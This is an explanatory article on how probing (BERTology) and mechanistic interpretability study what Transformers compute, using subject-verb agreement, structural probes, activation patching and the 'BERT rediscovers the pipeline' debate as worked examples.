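# BERTology and Mechanistic Interpretability: Two Ways of Finding Out What Transformers Compute

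## What is there inside a Transformer to explain?

The Transformer, a neural network design from 2017, underlies nearly all current language models. Engineers choose the shape of the network, the text it trains on and the task it trains for. Training then sets the millions or billions of numerical weights that determine what the network does with a sentence. Nobody writes in rules of grammar, so if a trained Transformer follows one, researchers have to examine the network or experiment on it to find out how.

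Two lines of research have tried to explain what Transformers compute. BERTology takes its name from BERT, a model that Google researchers presented in 2018. The field studies what BERT and related models represent about language, and in which layers. Mechanistic interpretability began with image-recognition networks and tries to reverse-engineer a network's computation into parts and connections that people can understand. Researchers from both lines have studied the same small piece of English grammar, which makes it a convenient place to start.

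In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with the plural subject "keys", although the nearest noun is the singular "cabinet". *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) turned this into a test for neural networks, which had to predict the verb's form from the words before it. The paper calls a noun like "cabinet" an agreement attractor, meaning that it stands between the subject and the verb and has the opposite number from the subject. A network that made the verb agree with the most recent noun would get every such sentence wrong. In ordinary text, though, a shortcut usually gives the right answer. A network given only the common nouns of each Wikipedia sentence still chose the right number about 96% of the time, but its error rate rose to 46% when the last noun before the verb was an attractor.

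The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that BERT-type and GPT-type models are both generally good at subject-verb agreement, but get worse as the distance between subject and verb grows. We can't tell from a good score how a model chooses the verb form. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) notes that models have trouble with some of the constructions that people find hard. This may mean that the models use a collection of specific patterns instead of one general rule, but we have to examine their internal computations to find out.

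### From tokens to a prediction

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "The keys to the cabinet" comes to five. For each token the model looks up a list of numbers, the token's first activation vector. In Pythia-1b, a small open model, the list has 2,048 entries. Sixteen layers then revise the five vectors in turn. Each layer has an attention block and an MLP block (a small feed-forward network), and both add their output to the vector they received. For one token, then,

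r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where r(i) is the activation vector after layer i, a(i) is what the attention block adds and m(i) is what the MLP block adds. In the standard design the MLP block takes r(i−1) + a(i) as its input. This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

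The model predicts the next word from the vector at the last token, which here is "cabinet". So the information that the subject is plural has to get from "keys" to "cabinet", and only attention can take it there, because every other operation works on one token at a time. An attention block consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head adds to a token the vector

h = Σ A(j) · x(j) · W

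where x(j) is the activation vector at token j. The weights A(j) sum to one, and the head computes them by comparing the receiving token's vector with each of the others. The matrix W, which training has fixed, determines what the head copies from those vectors and in what form. Where a head takes information from and what it takes are thus separate matters, a point that Elhage and colleagues stress. Pythia-1b has eight heads per layer, 128 in all.

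The MLP block multiplies a token's vector by one matrix and applies a nonlinear function to get the values of its neurons, of which Pythia-1b has 8,192 per layer. A second matrix gives each neuron an output vector. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes the block's output as the sum of these output vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's value. Each neuron therefore responds to some pattern in the incoming vector and adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to its response.

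After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at "cabinet" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function turns the scores into probabilities. Since this vector is a sum, researchers can work out, apart from a rescaling step, how much each head and neuron directly contributes to the difference between the scores of "are" and "is".

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, did this for Google's Gemma 2B on similar sentences. One head in layer 13 adds a vector to the last token. This vector points in one direction for singular subjects and in the opposite direction for plural ones. Neuron 2069 in the same layer's MLP block takes positive values for plural subjects, which raises the scores of "are" and "were", and negative values for singular subjects, which raises the scores of "is" and "has". Adding or subtracting the direction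 found with English sentences also switched the model's predicted verb between singular and plural in Spanish sentences.

Few parts are this easy to interpret. Pythia-1b has about 131,000 unlabeled neurons, and many neurons in language models respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One attempt to get around this difficulty uses sparse autoencoders, separate networks that split activation vectors into a larger set of parts.

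### BERT and GPT

GPT-type models learn to predict the next token, and their heads can draw only on the current token and those to its left, whereas BERT's heads draw on both sides. BERT would learn nothing from predicting the next word, because that word would already be in its input. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, therefore picked 15% of the tokens at random, replaced most of them with a mask marker, and trained the model to restore the originals. They also trained it to judge whether one passage really followed another. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers and 110 million weights, and the larger has 24 layers and 340 million.

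In the agreement test, BERT receives "The keys to the cabinet [MASK] on the table". The masked verb has its own position and activation vector, and BERT can also use the words after it to predict the verb. A GPT-type model has no separate position for the verb it is predicting, so its vector at "cabinet" has to be used both to represent the noun and to predict the verb.

BERT and Pythia-1b also seem to move information about the subject's number differently. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) reports that in the 12-layer BERT this information passes from noun to verb between layers 3 and 8, mostly through other tokens in the sentence. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) found that in Pythia-1b a single head near the end of the network carries most of it to the last token.

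*Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (Mueller, Xia and Linzen, 2022) directly compares BERT-type and GPT-type models. Mueller and colleagues changed the values of more and more neurons at once and recorded when the effect on the verb was largest. For simple English sentences, the effect peaked at 5.8% of the neurons in BERT and 25% in GPT-2. In XGLM, a multilingual model of the GPT type, the most important agreement neurons overlapped between languages more than expected by chance, though most still served one language. In multilingual BERT they rarely overlapped. Mueller and colleagues suggest that left-to-right processing may be part of the reason, but the models also differ in size, depth and training text, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause. In both types, the effects followed one pattern across the layers when subject and verb were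 adjacent and another when words stood between them.

Even within a single model, the heads that perform a task can change during training. Yao and colleagues found that two heads in the last layer of Pythia-1b carried the subject's grammatical number early in training. A head in layer 13 took over most of this role later, long after the model had learned to pass the test. A result about BERT therefore needs retesting before anyone applies it to a GPT-type model, as does a result about one GPT-type model before anyone applies it to another.

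### Readable, used, computed

Someone who explains how a model arrives at "are" may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

The most modest claim is that the subject's number can be read from the activations. To support it, a researcher trains a probe, a small classifier that takes activation vectors and predicts "singular" or "plural", and tests it on sentences not used in training. A high score shows that the activations correlate with the subject's number.

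The claim that the model uses this information to produce the verb needs further evidence, because an activation vector may contain the subject's number as a by-product that no later layer uses. Lasri and colleagues point out that a property must be extractable for a model to use it, but that extractability alone does not establish use. Evidence of use has to come from an intervention, in which researchers change the information inside the model and see whether the verb changes.

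The most ambitious claim is that certain steps compute the answer. For example, some neurons might respond to a plural subject, a head might move the result to the last token, and other neurons might raise the score of "are". Supporting such a claim requires intervening on the parts and on the connections between them, and showing that the parts together account for most of the behaviour, including on sentences that researchers didn't use to find them.

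Most of the interventions are forms of ablation or activation patching, and Yao and colleagues apply both to pairs like "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet". Their measure is the agreement gap, for the plural sentence

G = log [ p(are) / p(is) ]

In fully trained Pythia-1b the gap between the right and the wrong verb form averages 3.48, which makes the right form about 32 times as probable as the wrong one.

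Ablation removes a part's contribution. The researcher runs the model on "The keys to the cabinet" with the chosen neurons or heads set to zero, or to their average over many sentences, and measures the gap again. Yao and colleagues used averages to ablate a circuit of ten neurons at "keys", one attention head, and eight neurons at "cabinet". The gap fell from 3.48 to 0.76. A gap of zero would mean the model had no preference between the verb forms, so it had lost 78% of its preference.

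Activation patching replaces the values of chosen parts of the model with their values from another input. The researcher runs the model on "The key to the cabinet", stores the values of those parts, and then runs it on "The keys to the cabinet" with the stored values substituted. If those parts carry the subject's number, the model should now favour "is", even though the input is still plural. The gap did change sign, from 3.48 to −2.29, which makes the wrong form about ten times as probable as the right one. Exchanging the whole sentence would have taken the gap to −3.48, so patching 18 neurons and one head produced 83% of the full change.

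These are strong figures for so few parts, and they held up fairly well on sentences with relative clauses and on examples from Wikipedia, though the circuit failed on sentences with an added adverb. The circuit is also not a complete account. Yao and colleagues assembled it partly by hand, and they point out that a second head and some neurons at "to" also carry the subject's number. They left out the first MLP block because ablating it broke the model completely, and they suspect that the model first works out there that "keys" is plural. So the circuit describes how the number gets from the noun to the verb, but not how the model establishes it.

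Interventions can also mislead. Setting an activation to zero may put the model into a state that no real sentence would produce, so a drop in performance may only reflect general damage. Ferrando and colleagues also warn that later parts of a network sometimes compensate for a missing one, which makes an important part look dispensable. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) found no circuit whose removal much harmed agreement, possibly because several blocks compute the subject's number redundantly. A null result from ablation is therefore weak evidence that a part does nothing. Patching between matched sentences is usually more informative, because the sentences differ only in the property under study.

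### Two communities

Language researchers were asking such questions before BERT, as the 2016 agreement test shows. In 2018 they held the first BlackboxNLP workshop on analysing neural networks for language, and BERT soon became a common subject of their research. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) surveyed more than 150 studies of it.

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the other name, "mechanistic interpretability", to Chris Olah, who coined it and first used it publicly in a series of articles on circuits in image models that OpenAI researchers published between March 2020 and April 2021. The term was meant to distinguish this work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a classification and had drawn growing scepticism. Some of the group then moved to Anthropic and began studying language models. Elhage and colleagues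 started there with toy Transformers that had at most two layers and no MLP blocks, and admitted that they had so far had much less success with MLP blocks. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (June 2022) sets out the guiding analogy, in which a network's weights correspond to a compiled program, its activations to the program's memory, and its neurons, or directions in activation space, to variables whose names have been lost.

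By 2024 the word "mechanistic" had several meanings. Some people reserve it for research that establishes causes inside a network, and others use it for any study of a network's internals. Saphra and Wiegreffe add two social senses: work by people from the community around Olah's project and, most loosely, all interpretability research. In their view, when that community turned to language models it continued what language researchers were already doing, and the novelty was mainly cultural. Many of the newcomers came from outside the field because they worried that language models might threaten human survival. Until mid-2023 they published mostly on blogs and on forums such as LessWrong, while language researchers went to BlackboxNLP and the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics. BERTology researchers tended to draw on linguistics and the theory of formal languages,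 while mechanistic researchers tended to study circuits, training dynamics and later sparse autoencoders. The groups also used different vocabulary. For example, activation patching is also called causal mediation analysis, causal tracing and interchange intervention.

Language researchers soon complained that the newcomers were rediscovering their results. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote in 2023 that one prominent paper ignored about five years of relevant work, and Jacob Andreas remarked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". For example, a popular guide to mechanistic interpretability credited activation patching to a 2022 paper, but Saphra and Wiegreffe found that two 2020 papers had already applied it to neural networks.

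The history of the agreement test supports the complaint. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, set single neurons in GPT-2 to the values they would have had if the subject's number were reversed, and measured the effect on the verb. This is the same method as activation patching, and the paper appeared six months before the Anthropic group's first paper on language. But Saphra and Wiegreffe grant that the discovery of induction heads, which work with other heads to continue a repeated sequence, went beyond earlier studies of individual heads. Many language researchers have since adopted the "mechanistic" label, and the study by Yao and colleagues applies circuit analysis to the agreement test that Linzen and colleagues devised.

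## What does a probe find in BERT's layers?

To train a probe for the number of nouns at layer 6 of BERT, a researcher needs sentences in which someone has labelled each noun as singular or plural. The researcher freezes BERT's weights, so that the model cannot adapt to the new task, runs the sentences through it and stores the layer-6 vector at every noun. The probe then learns to predict the labels from the stored vectors. The simplest kind computes

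p(plural) = σ(w · x + b)

where x is the activation vector and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts only the weights w and the constant b. For the 12-layer BERT these come to 769 numbers, compared with 110 million in the model itself.

Researchers test the probe on new sentences, since even a small classifier can memorise some of its training data. A high score may still not show that BERT's layers contributed anything, because "keys" is plural in every sentence and the probe could succeed with a vector that represents only the word. Researchers therefore train a second probe on the vectors that BERT looks up before its first layer, when no information has yet moved between tokens, and count only the difference between the two scores as the contribution of context. Masking the verb makes the test stricter. The masked verb's looked-up vector is the same whatever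 the subject is, so a probe can find "plural" at that position only if attention has moved that information from elsewhere in the sentence.

### Edge probing

Many grammatical properties belong to a phrase or to a pair of words. *What Do You Learn from Context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) introduced edge probing, which tests for all of these with one kind of classifier. Each example consists of a sentence, one or two marked spans and a label. In "Mary pushed John", the spans might be "pushed" and "Mary", with the label "agent" because Mary does the pushing. The probe condenses the vectors inside each span into one fixed-length vector, joins the results and passes them through a small network with one hidden layer, which gives each possible label a probability.

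The probe receives only the vectors inside the marked spans. In one test sentence, "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand", the marked spans are "Disney" and "it". If the probe correctly labels them as referring to the same thing, the vectors at those two words must already contain something about the sentence around them. Marking the spans also makes the tasks easier than real parsing, because the probe doesn't have to find the phrases it labels.

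The table compares F1 scores for the 24-layer BERT with those for its looked-up word vectors. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the probe assigns wrong labels or misses correct ones.

| Task | Word vectors alone | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 88.1 | 96.9 |
| Type of phrase | 69.0 | 87.0 |
| Grammatical relation between two words | 80.2 | 95.4 |
| Type of entity (person, organisation and so on) | 91.8 | 96.5 |
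| Semantic role (who did what to whom) | 76.5 | 92.3 |
| Coreference in ordinary text | 75.7 | 91.4 |
| Coreference in deliberately ambiguous sentences | 53.0 | 61.4 |
| Real-world relation, such as cause and effect | 56.2 | 82.4 |

Context adds few points to the part-of-speech score because the word alone is so often enough to get the answer right, but BERT still closes about three quarters of the remaining gap to 100. The gains for phrases and grammatical relations are large. The score on sentences where only the meaning shows what a pronoun refers to rises by about eight points, with a margin of error of about six. The large gain for real-world relations is less impressive because a word like "caused" is often enough to identify the relation. When Tenney and colleagues gave the word-only probe an unordered list of the words in the sentence, it recovered more than 70% of what ELMo, an older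 recurrent network, had gained on this task. They concluded from the four models they tested that the vectors encode syntax better than higher-level meaning.

Two further checks on ELMo limit what can be concluded from such scores. A copy of ELMo with random weights above the word level also beat the word-only baseline, and training accounted for just over 70% of the full model's advantage over that baseline. A probe would therefore find some of the same information in any network that mixes neighbouring words. In the second check, a probe that used no language model but was given two words on either side of the target closed 79% of the gap between the word-only baseline and ELMo. Most of the contextual information therefore came from nearby words, although ELMo kept its lead on words that were far apart.

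These BERT scores come from a weighted sum of all the layers, with weights that the probe learns. The weighted sum scored one to three points higher than the top layer alone, which suggests that the most useful information is in the intermediate layers. The next section covers whether different tasks peak at different depths.

### A parse tree as a set of distances

Edge probing tests one phrase or pair at a time. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for the whole parse tree. In the kind of tree they used, each word except the main verb has a link to the word it depends on. For "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the tree links "keys" to "are", "to" to "keys", and "cabinet" to "to". "Keys" is therefore only one link from "are", although it is four words away, while the adjacent word "cabinet" is three links away. If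 a model's vectors reflected these distances, later layers could use them to tell the subject from the attractor.

The structural probe predicts the number of links between words i and j as

d(i, j) = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

where h_i and h_j are the activation vectors of the two words at one layer. The matrix B is the only thing the probe learns. It picks out those parts of the difference between the vectors that have to do with syntax, and the squared length of the result is the predicted distance. For "keys" and "are" this should come to 1, and for "cabinet" and "are" to 3. Training adjusts B to bring predicted and true distances as close together as possible, over all pairs of words in each sentence of the Penn Treebank, a collection of news text with hand-corrected parse trees. One matrix has to work for every sentence.

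The squared length suits trees. If every link were a step of length 1 at right angles to all the others, then by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance between two words would equal the number of links between them. Hewitt and Manning chose the squared length because it worked better in practice.

To get a tree from the distances, they linked all the words so that the total predicted distance was as small as possible, then counted how many of these links were also in the annotated tree. This score ignored the links' direction. To find the direction, they trained a second matrix to predict how deep each word lies in the tree, so that the deeper of two linked words is the dependent one.

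The probe recovered 82.5% of the links from the best layer of BERT-large, layer 15 of 24, and 79.8% from layer 7 of the 12-layer model. Linking each word to the next one gets 48.9%, because neighbouring words are often linked. In the example sentence, this shortcut finds five of the eight links and misses the one between subject and verb. Vectors for isolated words reached 26.8%, and the best baseline, an untrained recurrent layer on top of such vectors, reached 59.8%. With the second matrix, the probe found the root of the tree in 89.4% of sentences, compared with 64.4% for the best baseline.

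The probe learns from annotated trees, and a sufficiently powerful classifier might learn to parse by itself. The low baselines show that this probe could not do so from uninformative vectors. Hewitt and Manning accept that a deep network would almost certainly parse better from the same activations, but its success would reveal less about how BERT arranges the information. They also found that letting B keep more than 64 or 128 of BERT-large's 1,024 dimensions did not improve the trees.

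The average of 82.5% doesn't measure how well the probe handles attractors, such as plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. In a blog post, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* (2019), Hewitt showed the probe's trees for four sentences with more and more of these nouns. The probe kept subject and verb close together in all four, and largely did so even when the verb had the wrong form. But the trees also contained mistakes, such as "the" attached to a verb, and Hewitt left a systematic study to others.

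In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) tested the structural probe and a more elaborate relative on 80,000 generated sentences, such as "The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves". They applied both probes to BERT-large and to two GPT-type models, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B. Their results are less encouraging than the four examples. Even with a single phrase between subject and verb, the noun next to the verb misled the probe. The probe did worse when the two nouns were both singular or both plural, so the form of the verb apparently helps it to find the subject. Distance alone also lowered accuracy. In sentences with only adverbs between subject and verb, accuracy on the subject-verb link was 40 percentage points lower by the time the two words were three positions apart. Deeply nested structures also lowered the scores, but the predictability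 of the words made little difference. Overall, the probes still recovered far more links than a baseline that used the raw distances between activation vectors.

The mistake of treating "cabinet" as the subject may come from the probe rather than the models. Neighbouring words are usually syntactically linked in ordinary text, so a probe trained on it may learn a preference for neighbours that the model doesn't share. This explanation is plausible because BERT-type models generally choose the right verb form in sentences with attractors. It would also mean that the structural probe is poorly suited to sentences in which the syntactically linked words aren't next to each other.

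### The picture in 2020

Rogers and colleagues reviewed what probes and other methods had found in the first two years after BERT's release. They saw a broad consensus that the middle layers were the most informative about syntax. Syntax trees were easiest to recover from layers 6 to 9 of the 12-layer model and 14 to 19 of the 24-layer one, and tests of subject-verb agreement gave the best results around layers 8 and 9. BERT matched verbs with their subjects even in meaningless sentences. Probes were less successful at recovering the labels of distant parent nodes in a tree.

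Other experiments didn't fit this picture well. BERT handled negation poorly, and some of its predictions stayed the same when researchers shuffled the words, cut sentences short or removed subjects and objects. Rogers and colleagues considered whether BERT's syntactic knowledge was incomplete or its tasks didn't require that knowledge. They thought the second explanation more likely, because extra training on parsing had made little difference to performance on practical language tasks.

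The evidence on meaning was also mixed. Probes could recover entity types and semantic roles. To complete "to tip a ...", BERT ranked "waiter" above "chef" and "chef" above "robin", roughly as a person would. Yet replacing the names in a coreference task changed 85% of the model's predictions, even though probes for entity types scored highly. Being able to recover "person" from a vector evidently doesn't guarantee that the model handles different people's names alike. BERT also represented numbers badly, partly because it splits similar numbers into quite different tokens.

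Researchers tested BERT's world knowledge mostly by having it fill in blanks. For some types of facts, it could compete with systems that draw on a knowledge base. It could complete sentences about people walking into houses and about houses being big, but could not infer that houses are bigger than people. Some of its correct answers rested on stereotypes. For example, it predicted that a person with an Italian-sounding name was Italian, whether or not this was true. These findings describe a model from 2018, not today's language models.

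The survey also reported doubts about the methods. If a more complex probe recovers more information, it is unclear how much of the result comes from the model and how much from the probe. Different methods could also give contradictory results. RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, did worse than BERT with one way of extracting trees and better with another.

### Counting the studies

A more recent review, *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), covers 337 articles on syntax in Transformer language models, published up to July 2025, with more than 3,000 individual results. Of the 147 studies that used probes, 85% reported recovering syntactic information. Fifty-six studies reported where in the model probing worked best, most often naming the middle layers. The review cautions that the border between "middle" and "upper" layers varies from study to study,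 and that most studies describe syntax as stronger in the middle layers rather than confined to them.

The 85% figure relies on each study's own conclusions, since Graichen and colleagues did not reanalyse the data. They also point out that positive findings are more likely to be published. This bias may be worse than usual for probes, because a failed probe is hard to interpret. The information may be absent, the classifier may have been too simple, or the training set may have been too small, and a researcher who cannot tell which has little to publish. Nobody knows how many such failures are missing from the count.

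The studies are also far from independent. BERT accounts for 30% of the results in the review, or 58% with its variants included, and English is the only language studied in 69% of the articles. So the count strongly supports the claim that probes can recover English syntax from BERT-type models, which few people would now dispute, but it gives much weaker support to claims about Transformers in general or about other languages.

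One comparison in the review suggests that publication bias is not the only difficulty. On BLiMP, a set of English sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not, models typically score above 85% on agreement but below 75% on constructions that involve meaning, such as quantifiers. Probing studies report success about equally often for all kinds of syntax. If a successful probe indicated how well a model handles a construction, probes should succeed less often where models score lower. Graichen and colleagues take the mismatch as further evidence that probing alone does not reliably show how good a model's syntactic representations are or whether the model uses them.

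Researchers seem to have responded to such criticism. Probing studies on BERT-type models fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, after an influential critique by Belinkov, and probing has become less common across the field.

### Probing newer models for grammaticality

Some newer studies still use probing for questions that a model's output cannot easily answer. A language model assigns a probability to every sentence, but a probable sentence need not be grammatical. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" contains a common mistake, and people may well write it more often than a correct sentence with a long and unusual message. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked whether GPT-type models represent grammaticality separately from probability.

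Wang and colleagues made their own training data instead of training the probe on the tests that linguists have compiled. They took 50,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank and old books and damaged a copy of each by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring words. Another language model checked a sample and judged about 94% of the damaged sentences ungrammatical. The probe, a simple linear classifier like those described above, learned to tell originals from damaged copies using only the activation vector at the last token. They trained such probes for six open models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, with one to nine billion weights. Middle layers generally worked best, as they had in BERT.

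The researchers then tested the probes on sentences from BLiMP and two other English tests, whose errors are much subtler than random damage. For comparison, they also ranked the sentences by the average log probability that the model gave to their tokens. In pairs that differed only in subject-verb agreement, the probe scored the correct sentence higher in 88% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 79% to 88% for log probability. The probe's advantage was larger when a correct and an incorrect sentence were drawn at random from the agreement items instead of paired. It then scored the correct one higher with a probability of 0.76 to 0.86, compared with 0.60 to 0.64 for log probability. Log probability did better on some other constructions, including pairs that test ellipsis.

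The probe might have learned to detect any kind of oddity, so Wang and colleagues tested it on pairs like "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", which are both grammatical but not equally plausible. The probe did clearly worse than probability on these pairs, as expected of a measure of grammar. Its scores also correlated only weakly to moderately with sentence probability. Probes trained on English did better than probability on most tests in six other languages. With Gemma 2 9B, the probe scored 0.83 on randomly drawn Swedish sentences, compared with 0.66 for probability. On Dutch sentence pairs, however, probability did better with all four models tested.

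The design addresses one of the standing objections to probes, that the probe may have learned the task itself. A linear classifier given a single vector cannot compare a subject with its verb, and its training data contained no systematic agreement errors. The model must therefore have encoded whatever distinguishes "the keys are" from "the keys is" in the last token's vector. But the researchers did not intervene on that vector, so their results do not show whether the model uses the distinction.

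## Does BERT process language in the order of a classical pipeline?

Before neural networks, software for analysing text usually worked in stages. One program labelled each word as a noun, a verb and so on. A parser used these labels to build a tree of the sentence's grammar, and further programs found names and identified who did what to whom and which phrases referred to the same thing. Each program relied on the output of earlier ones, so a wrong label could cause errors in every later stage.

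Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, looked for the same sequence in the layers of BERT-large. Nobody had built this sequence into the model, so finding it would mean that BERT had learned the engineers' division of labour by predicting masked words. They found roughly this order, and many later papers summarise the result as "BERT works like a pipeline". But in a classical pipeline, later stages also use the output of earlier ones, as the parser used part-of-speech labels. Finding parts of speech in lower layers and trees in higher ones with probes doesn't show whether BERT built the trees from the parts of speech.

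### Two measures of depth

Tenney, Das and Pavlick used edge probing on eight tasks, from part of speech to coreference and real-world relations. One task, semantic proto-roles, concerns properties of a participant in an event, such as whether it acted on purpose.

For the first measure, the probe receives a weighted sum of the vectors from all layers,

h = γ · Σ s(l) · x(l)

where x(l) is the activation vector at layer l, and layer 0 is the looked-up word vector. The weights s(l) are positive and sum to one, and γ only sets the overall scale. The probe learns separate weights for each task, and a high weight suggests that it found that layer useful. The centre of gravity, Σ l · s(l), is the average depth of the weights. It can mislead when they have no single peak. A probe with half its weight on layer 4 and half on layer 20 has its centre of gravity at layer 12, which it doesn't use at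 all. Equal weights on layers 0 to 24 also give 12.

The second measure comes from a series of probes. The first has access only to layer 0, the next to layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the top. If S(l) is the score of the probe that has access to all layers up to l, then layer l adds a gain of Δ(l) = S(l) − S(l−1). The expected layer is the average depth of these gains:

E = Σ l · Δ(l) / Σ Δ(l)

To take invented numbers, suppose a probe scores 80 with layer 0 alone, 88 once it also has layer 1, 92 with layer 2 and still 92 with layer 3. The gains are 8, 4 and 0, so

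E = (1 × 8 + 2 × 4 + 3 × 0) / (8 + 4 + 0) = 16/12 ≈ 1.33

The 80 points that the word vector earns by itself don't enter the calculation, so the expected layer describes only what context adds.

The formula also assumes that an extra layer never makes the probe worse. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim, 2020) used similar probes on Dutch text and found that later layers sometimes lowered the score, probably because the probes had overfitted their training data. Such a drop counts as a negative gain, which lowers the expected layer even though the model has not processed anything earlier.

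### The order in BERT-large

On both measures, part of speech came first, followed by phrases, grammatical relations, semantic roles and coreference. The 12-layer BERT showed the same general order, with tasks at similar relative depths.

Entity types are harder to place. The abstract of the 2019 paper lists them after parsing, while de Vries and colleagues, summarising the same results, list them before grammatical relations. Many entities can be labelled with hardly any context, and the probe could label them correctly as soon as it had layer 1, which gives the task a low expected layer. But the score kept improving in the higher layers, perhaps because some distinctions, such as that between a place and an organisation, need more context.

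Syntax was easier to locate than meaning. The weights for syntactic tasks were high on a few layers, whereas those for proto-roles and real-world relations were nearly equal across the network. The harder examples of these two tasks also became solvable gradually over almost all layers. Their centres of gravity are therefore weak evidence of where in the network BERT handles them. Tenney, Das and Pavlick left open whether BERT struggles to represent such information or whether it is inherently harder to localise.

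The two measures also disagreed about absolute depth. For many tasks, the gains were largest in layers 1 to 7, while the weights were highest in layers 9 to 20. The researchers suggest that the early gains come from easy examples that a probe can guess from shallow statistics, and that difficult examples may not be resolved until much later layers. So BERT does not parse at any single layer, even if parsing comes before coreference on average.

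### A revised decision

Tenney, Das and Pavlick also followed individual sentences through the layers. In a sentence about baseball that began "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the entity probe first labelled "toronto" as a place. In higher layers, the semantic-role probe identified "toronto" as the thing smoked, and the entity label then changed to "organisation", which is correct because the sentence is about the team. In another sentence, the probes first treated "today" as a date, but in higher layers they treated "china today" as the name of a television network.

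In classical software, the entity program usually could not correct its output after a later program had worked out the semantic roles. BERT's layers also run in only one direction, but every layer can change the vector at "toronto", so later layers can revise what earlier ones put there. The paper's abstract describes such revisions as frequent, but the two examples can't establish how frequent they are, because the researchers searched for ambiguous sentences.

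The examples also don't establish that the semantic role caused the new entity label, only that one of the probes' answers changed before the other. Each depth has its own trained classifier, so some changes from layer to layer may come from the classifiers rather than from BERT.

Tenney, Das and Pavlick acknowledged that probes cannot rule out a pattern or show how the model uses one. They recommended combining probing with studies of the model's behaviour.

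### Longer spans, later layers

The tasks also differ in how far apart the relevant words are. A name is often one or two words long, but a pronoun may be far from the person it refers to. If BERT needs more layers to connect distant words, coreference will seem to come late even if the model has no special stage for it.

Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, tested this with the 12-layer BERT on seven of the eight tasks, omitting part of speech. They defined context length as the distance between the first and last tokens that the probe has to label. The context length is four for the link between "keys" and "are" in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". They trained each probe on all the data, then computed the expected layer separately for test examples of different lengths. For coreference, semantic roles, grammatical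 relations and real-world relations, the expected layer rose as they included longer examples.

This can reverse the order of two tasks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the expected layer for grammatical relations is 3 in short examples and 6 in long ones, while for entities it is 4 and 7. Relations come first at either length. But if most of a dataset's relation examples are long and most of its entity examples are short, the averages will be close to 6 and 4, and entities will seem to come first. Slobodkin and colleagues found this reversal in BERT. Grammatical relations had a lower expected layer than entities in every range of context lengths, but a higher one when the researchers compared relations at lengths of nine or more to entities at lengths of three to five.

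They could obtain 196 different rankings of the seven tasks by choosing the mix of lengths separately for each task. Seven tasks allow 5,040 rankings, so the tasks do constrain the order, though far less than a fixed pipeline would. Some of the 196 require mixes that no ordinary text would contain. A fairer comparison gives both tasks in a pair the same mix of lengths, but even this changed the results considerably and reversed the order of some pairs. The gap between the expected layers became more than 50 times as large for one pair, a change of 1.24 layers, and shrank by 86% for another.

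Slobodkin and colleagues reproduced the original measurements and objected only to the interpretation. Their experiment shows that a task's expected layer also depends on the dataset used to measure it. Some differences between tasks remained at equal lengths, so the experiment doesn't show that length is the whole explanation.

Niu, Lu and Penn reached a similar verdict in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (2022) with a different probe, GridLoc, which uses a token's position in the sentence as well as the layer. They compared results across training rounds and random starting points, and found the evidence for a pipeline-like separation of layers inconclusive. They did think BERT's organisation had a linguistic basis, but they found stronger regularities than depth alone could explain.

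### Dutch, multilingual and retrained models

De Vries and colleagues used four tasks (part of speech, grammatical relations, entities and coreference) to probe the Dutch BERT model BERTje and a multilingual BERT trained on 104 languages. In both models, the tasks followed roughly the same order as in the English one. For every task, the most useful layers came earlier in the multilingual model than in BERTje. The results for part of speech and grammatical relations were consistent across two collections of text from different genres.

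A closer look at parts of speech revealed a less tidy order. The researchers trained a separate probe on each layer of both models, 26 in all. All the probes correctly classified the same 85% of the test words, leaving 1,720 that at least one probe got wrong. On these words, accuracy for closed classes such as pronouns improved over roughly the first six layers, then levelled off. The probes recognised nouns in earlier layers than verbs, while adjectives and adverbs became harder to identify towards the top layers.

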